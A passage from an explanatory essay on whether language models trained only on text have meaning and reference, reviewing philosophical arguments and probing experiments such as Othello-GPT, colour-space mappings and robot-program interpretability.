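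The next test used subtitles from Chinese television. Mandarin speakers often drop pronouns, so a line may literally read "have chewing gum?" and the viewer has to infer "you". About 20 per cent of the 904,996 lines had a dropped pronoun, and the task was to identify which of 12 pronouns belonged in each line, whether or not it had been dropped. The estimated limit on accuracy was about 93 per cent. Copying the pronoun when it was present and otherwise guessing "I" scored 85 per cent, and decoders using the vectors of six recent models scored barely higher.

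That limit is probably too low. The calculation treats each line as one of 13 forms, one for each visible pronoun and one for a missing pronoun, but the models received the whole line. The other words may reduce the uncertainty and cannot increase it, so the true limit is at least this high.

The last test used a game in which one player describes one of three coloured squares, for instance as "Darkish red", and another picks it out. Given only the description, the decoder had to estimate the colour to within a set distance. All six models scored below the estimated limit of 70 per cent. This limit comes from a second theorem, for continuous meanings, whose proof has a gap. The proof divides the space of colours among reference points and assumes that a close enough estimate always has the same nearest point as the true colour. But if the points are 0 and 1 and the permitted error is 0.5,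 an estimate of 0.51 is close enough to a true value of 0.49, yet the estimate is nearest to 1 and the true value is nearest to 0.

Theorem 1 has no such gap, but it supports less than the paper's title suggests. It applies to human readers as much as to machines. A native Mandarin speaker who sees one subtitle without its pronoun may be unable to tell who is meant, but still knows Mandarin. The theorem therefore bounds how much a single utterance reveals, and does not show that a learner with only text must fail to learn the language.

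A chatbot that receives the earlier conversation also has part of what the theorem counts as context. Written text often supplies more, as when a novelist mentions who is asking whom for chewing gum. For a model trained on whole documents, the limit depends on how much of the relevant context writers put into words. Experiments on isolated subtitles and colour descriptions do not measure this.

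## Replies from philosophy and tests of whether text-trained models represent the world

Bender and Koller's conclusion follows quickly if meaning links expressions to things outside language and a model receives only expressions. Several philosophers and cognitive scientists reject this definition and deny that meaning has to be such a link. Others accept the definition but argue that a model trained on text can have meaning anyway.

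### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argued that models that predict text well have some of the meaning of words, even if they have never encountered a dog or a coconut. In their view, what a word means depends mainly on how its concept relates to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. They held that a system has such roles if its internal states relate to each other in the right way, whatever data it learned from, and that such models have acquired some of these relations.

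Their main support for the first premise is the example of the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or, in a post office run by intelligent ants, consist of a pheromone. These stamps share no physical feature, but each is something one pays for and attaches to a letter to get it delivered. "Perpetual motion machine" also has a meaning, although no such machine can exist.

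For the third premise, they pointed out that people's concepts generated the text. Gravity causes the moon's movements, so one can build a theory of gravity from them. In the same way, a learner might recover relations between concepts from text. They also cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's network for predicting protein shapes, which often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion although its training data included no such ions.

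The stamp example proves less than it was meant to. Nobody has thought of every possible stamp, so people cannot have learned the word from a complete list of its referents, but it may still have referents that help determine its meaning. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" may be meaningful only because "motion" and "machine" refer to something.

A more serious objection comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, "water" had the same conceptual role on both planets, yet it referred to H₂O on one and XYZ on the other. Conceptual role therefore can't determine what a word refers to. Piantadosi and Hill partly allowed for this by treating reference as an optional aspect of a word's role, relevant only to some concepts. That is a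 large concession, because reference is presumably relevant to "water", "dog" and "coconut".

### Words that inherit their reference

Putnam's example can also support the case for the models. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, drew on externalism, the view that a word's reference depends more on its history in a community than on what any one speaker knows.

Suppose that Luke, a student, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and it wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano. His only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel, but he still refers to Peano because the name reached him through a chain of speakers that began with Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their marks would refer to nobody.

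The words in a model's training text have histories like this. If a model belongs to the community that uses those words, its "Peano" refers to Peano, even if the model has no access to the history. Mandelkern and Linzen argued that whether a model's words refer depends on whether it belongs to that community, and that a lack of experience with apples or mathematicians does not settle the question. They did not claim to have shown that models do belong.

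Mandelkern and Linzen also noted that their conclusion is narrower than the one Bender and Koller denied. They asked only whether a system's words have meanings, not whether the system can learn the relation between words and meanings, which was Bender and Koller's question. Many people refer to beeches without being able to tell one from an elm. In the same way, the octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts even if the octopus couldn't pick one out.

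Sceptics can reply that reference also requires an intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, that language models cannot plausibly have these, and that deferring to a community is no substitute. Mandelkern and Linzen had already rejected the demanding version of this requirement, because Luke refers to Peano even though he intends to talk about whoever proved incompleteness. They took more seriously a weaker version, which requires only an implicit intention to use the word as others do. Young children meet this condition without being able to explain it. Mandelkern and Linzen left open whether a model can meet it.

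In their closing example, Izzy grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns English entirely from a screen. When he writes about Peano, he does seem to refer to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. It doesn't answer sceptics who say a model lacks the necessary intention, because Izzy is a person who can want things.

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), considered whether a model's text could have meaning, as a library book does, even if the model has no intentions. They argued that even an n-gram model, which picks each word using counts of short word sequences, produces meaningful text, because the text inherits its meaning from the people who wrote the original. This account works less well when a model makes up a name for a new thing, since the name has no human history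 to inherit. One possible explanation for the name's meaning is that the model has intentions, which would reopen the dispute that the library comparison was supposed to avoid.

### States with the function of tracking the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) looked for meaning in a model's vectors. They borrowed two conditions from a family of theories about how brains represent things. Under these theories, an internal state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a selection process gave it the function of carrying that information.

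The second condition makes error possible. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping explains why hearts exist today, and a heart that stops pumping is failing to perform that function. Likewise, a state with the function of tracking dogs misrepresents the world if it responds to a fox.

Carrying information is the easier condition for a language model to meet, because text reflects the world its writers live in. The model gets this information indirectly, but most people also know about enriched uranium only from what others have told them. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière relied mainly on the training that follows the initial word prediction. When people rate a model's answers partly for accuracy, training favours internal states that help it give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. They suggested more tentatively that word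 prediction alone could sometimes meet the condition, since it is often more efficient to represent the situation behind a text than to memorise the many ways of describing it. BERT was never trained on ratings of its answers, so only the tentative argument could apply to it.

On this view, a model does not need pictures or a body. *Language writ large*, by contrast, holds that models completely lack the sensorimotor grounding that lets people connect words with their referents. Coelho Mollo and Millière answered that linking the word "dog" to an image of a dog only links one representation to another, which leaves unexplained how the image comes to represent dogs.

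Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objected that the theory was built for organisms whose states evolved for tasks such as feeding and fleeing, whereas training selects a model's states for producing acceptable language. On this view, any connection with the world belongs to the human raters. This is a strong objection to the argument from ratings. If most raters believe that the colour red enrages bulls, a model is rewarded more for agreeing with them than for being right, so its states may have acquired the function of tracking what raters believe. The objection is weaker when software checks the answer, for example by running a program the model has written, because the reward then depends on what the program does.

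Critics of the argument from prediction alone include Ma and Narayanan, who hold that ungrounded statistics are enough to predict even a signal as complex as language. If so, accurate prediction would not by itself be evidence that a model has states that track the world, and researchers would have to look for those states inside the network.

The appeal to history also has an odd consequence, which Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. Suppose an untrained model happened to start with exactly the same parameters as a trained one. The two would give identical answers, but the untrained model's states would represent nothing, because nothing selected them. Examining a network's present workings would therefore not be enough to establish that its states have meaning. In a 2026 blog post, they added that even if models represent the world, they may divide it up in ways that match no human concepts.

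Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepted that models can inherit reference from human use, but thought this left too much unexplained. A chain of speakers may connect "Paris" to a city, but it doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee proposed that each expression has a referential profile, which includes descriptions, inferences and habits of correction, and that training turns the traces of these profiles in text into relations among vectors. The result would be a derivative form of reference without human understanding. Interpretability researchers can look for these relations, but a sceptic could accept the whole account and still describe the result as a very detailed record of how people use "Paris".

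### Looking inside the models

In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), Ellie Pavlick argued that the debate should concentrate on such evidence. She asked whether language models could help explain how people understand language. She thought the answer depended on the representations and procedures behind a model's behaviour, and that it was too early to rule models out for lacking symbols or grounding. A sceptic would reply that Bender and Koller's claim was about what meaning is, so no discovery about a network could refute it.

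Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, surveyed both sides and identified a contrast that experiments can address: understanding might rely on statistical correlations or on mental models of the causes behind events. They suggested that understanding may come in distinct kinds with different strengths, and that a yes-or-no answer on whether models understand would hide these differences. The experiments below mostly test an intermediate possibility, that a model trained on text has internal states arranged like the situation the text describes.

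### Colours and directions

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors for colour words in several text-only models, including BERT, with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. They tested whether pairs of words with similar vectors name similar colours, and whether a linear transformation could map the vectors onto the colour space. Both tests showed a significant correspondence, which was better on average for warm colours than for cool ones. Text evidently retains some information about how yellow relates to orange, even though reporting bias may distort how often people write that bananas are yellow.

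A model can't work out which colour is which from such correspondences alone. The same problem arises with compass directions. North, east, south and west form a square, and there are eight ways to rotate or reflect a square without changing any of its distances. A learner that knew only the distances would have eight equally good ways to match the words with the directions. If somebody pointed out north, two would remain, because east and west could still be swapped, and pointing out east as well would leave only one. A learner with the right structure may need very little contact with the world to match its words to what they refer to.

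Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this idea in 2022. They drew small grids out of text characters, with one character marking a position, and gave models a few examples labelled with some of the direction words. The models then had to label new grids, including ones whose correct labels were missing from the examples. For colours, the examples paired names with RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue. The models had to produce the codes for other names.

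Smaller models failed, but GPT-3 could often generalise from the examples to other words. It could have memorised RGB codes from web pages, so the researchers also rotated the spaces, which changes every answer but keeps the relations between them. GPT-3 still generalised to rotated grids. As a further control, the researchers scrambled the assignments so that the relations between words were no help. The result supports Julian Michael's point about how the octopus could learn "lavender". However, the "world" in these experiments was still made of characters and numbers, so GPT-3 matched one set of symbols with another.

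Language models also encode some information about real geography. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2021 study by Liétard and colleagues, who probed language models for the coordinates of cities and for which countries share a border. All the models did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

### Beakers and board games

In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas studied whether text-trained models represent situations that change during a story, unlike colours and compass points, which stay fixed. They used BART and T5, which combine an encoder with a component that generates text. One set of texts contained instructions for pouring and draining coloured liquids from beakers. A linear probe could recover the current contents of each beaker from the encoder's vectors, even when no sentence stated them.

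To test whether the model used this information, they also edited the vectors. They took one text in which the first beaker is emptied and another in which the second is emptied, and combined their vectors into a set that should represent both beakers as empty. The model's next sentences tended to fit this situation, which neither text had described. This is good evidence that the vectors affect what the model writes in the way a description of the beakers would.

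The ability was not very robust in models of that period. In 2023 Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster tested whether models could track objects that people moved between boxes. GPT-3 could not do so reliably, but versions of GPT-3.5, which had trained on much more computer code, could.

Games give researchers complete control over the world behind the text. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello that a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. The model received each game as a sequence of square names, with no rules or board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with about 93 per cent before.

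Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the model's vectors whether each square was black, white or empty. At best, a probe with a hidden layer was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time on an untrained network. They then changed the vectors so that the probe read one disc as flipped, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. The edit worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model cannot simply have been recalling games from its training data.

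Linear probes were still wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, which suggested that the model stored the board in a complicated form. Neel Nanda and colleagues found a simpler explanation in 2023. The model does not record discs as black or white but as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Let *s* be 1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let *t* be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then

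colour = s · t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. No weighted sum of *s* and *t* gives this product, so a linear probe for colour fails although one for *s* succeeds. Nanda's group could flip a disc just by moving the vector along one direction. It is a small example of a model dividing up its world differently from the people studying it.

Othello is an unusually favourable case, as Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge. It has a fixed set of pieces and strict rules, and the list of moves determines the board. Ordinary text leaves most of the situation it describes unstated, so success on Othello is weak evidence about how much of the world a general model represents.

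### Programs and their hidden steps

Charles Jin and Martin Rinard's 2024 study comes closest to Bender and Koller's case of a model that learns Java from code alone. They trained a transformer on programs that steer a robot around a grid. Before each program, the training text gave several starting grids and the final grids the program should produce, but never the grids in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program 92.4 per cent of the time.

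Jin and Rinard trained a probe on the model's vectors, recorded as it wrote each program, to predict where the robot would be and which way it would face after each instruction. The probe became more accurate over the course of the model's training. To check whether the probe was working out the program's effects itself, they changed the meanings of the instructions, so that "turn left" might turn the robot right. They recalculated the robot's path under the new meanings and trained new probes on the same vectors. If the vectors contained only the list of instructions, a probe should learn either set of meanings about equally well. The new probes did clearly worse, so the vectors must have contained something specific to the instructions' original meanings.

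This answers the doubt about the probe, but the experimenters changed the labels and not the network, so the result doesn't show that the model used the intermediate positions when it wrote programs. The study also doesn't refute the original Java case, because Bender and Koller's model had no access to inputs or outputs. But it supports Michael's reply about unit tests, since the model learned to interpret its examples just by predicting the next token.

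### Do text and images lead to the same place?

If text preserves the structure of the world, a model trained on text and a model trained on images might end up with similar vectors. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that this is happening as models improve, and named the idea the Platonic representation hypothesis. They took about a thousand images with captions. For each pair, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, and counted the overlap:

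alignment = average of (neighbours in both lists / 10)

Language models that predicted text better had higher scores. Xie and Alanwar cite the trend as one sign of convergence. The highest score was only about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for two unrelated models, so the agreement is real, but the models still disagreed on more than eight of ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference. The captions also limit what the score can show, because they describe the pictures and include only what somebody thought worth mentioning. Xie and Alanwar cite another study in which language models recovered the boundaries of human categories but missed finer distinctions that people make.

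Jiaang Li, Yova Kementchedjhieva and Anders Søgaard tried to map the vectors of vision models onto those of language models, including BERT, with a linear transformation. They described the two sets of vectors as partially converging, to a degree that depended on how common a word was, how many senses it had and how varied its images were. They needed matched words and images to find the transformation, so the system had some information from outside language.

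A 2025 study by Dominik Schnaus and colleagues matched image vectors to word vectors using only the distances within each set, with no image-word pairs to start from. In many cases the matches were much better than chance. This bears directly on Bender and Koller's example of text and unconnected photographs. But the researchers worked with small sets of categories and looked for sets that were likely to match well. The study shows that the distances can contain enough information to match images to words, but not that a model would make the connection by itself.

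Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied how a connection forms when training does supply both sides. They used transcripts of children's conversations that include notes on the scene. Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the model had to learn that "book" in a scene goes with "book" in conversation. They measured this with 100 common nouns, comparing the model's surprise at a spoken word when the scene contained the matching object and when it contained another:

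gain = average of [ log p(spoken "book" | book in the scene) − log p(spoken "book" | toy in the scene) ]

If the two probabilities were 0.20 and 0.05, the gain would be log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The gain became positive during training and was larger than token co-occurrence counts could explain. In the middle layers, certain attention heads carried information from the object in the scene to the point where the model predicted the spoken word. The pattern also appeared when the researchers replaced the notes with images, and in a newer design without attention, but not in LSTMs.

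They call this symbol grounding. The term is generous for the transcripts, because the "scene" was also text and the model learned to connect two vocabularies. The version with images is closer to what most people mean by the term, though Coelho Mollo and Millière would still ask whether training had given the model's states the function of tracking objects and not just patterns of pixels.

### Whether a matching structure is meaning

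The philosophical replies lead to different conclusions even about Othello-GPT, the model whose world researchers know best. If meaning is conceptual role, the model's internal state for a square has at least a simple meaning, because it relates to the other squares and to the legal moves as it should. Coelho Mollo and Millière also count the state as representing the board, since training selected it for carrying that information. Externalism gives less support for meaning here, because although people invented the names of the squares, a program picked the moves in the training games at random, and no player used the names to refer to anything. By Bender and Koller's definition there is no meaning, because nobody intended to communicate anything by the moves.

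People who hold these views can agree on every fact about the network, but the experiments still matter to some of the views. If editing a disc in the network's internal state had not changed the predicted moves, there would have been little reason to think that the state tracked the board, and both favourable verdicts would have lost their support. Such a result could not have weakened an argument from communicative intent, and for the same reason a model's failure does not strengthen it.
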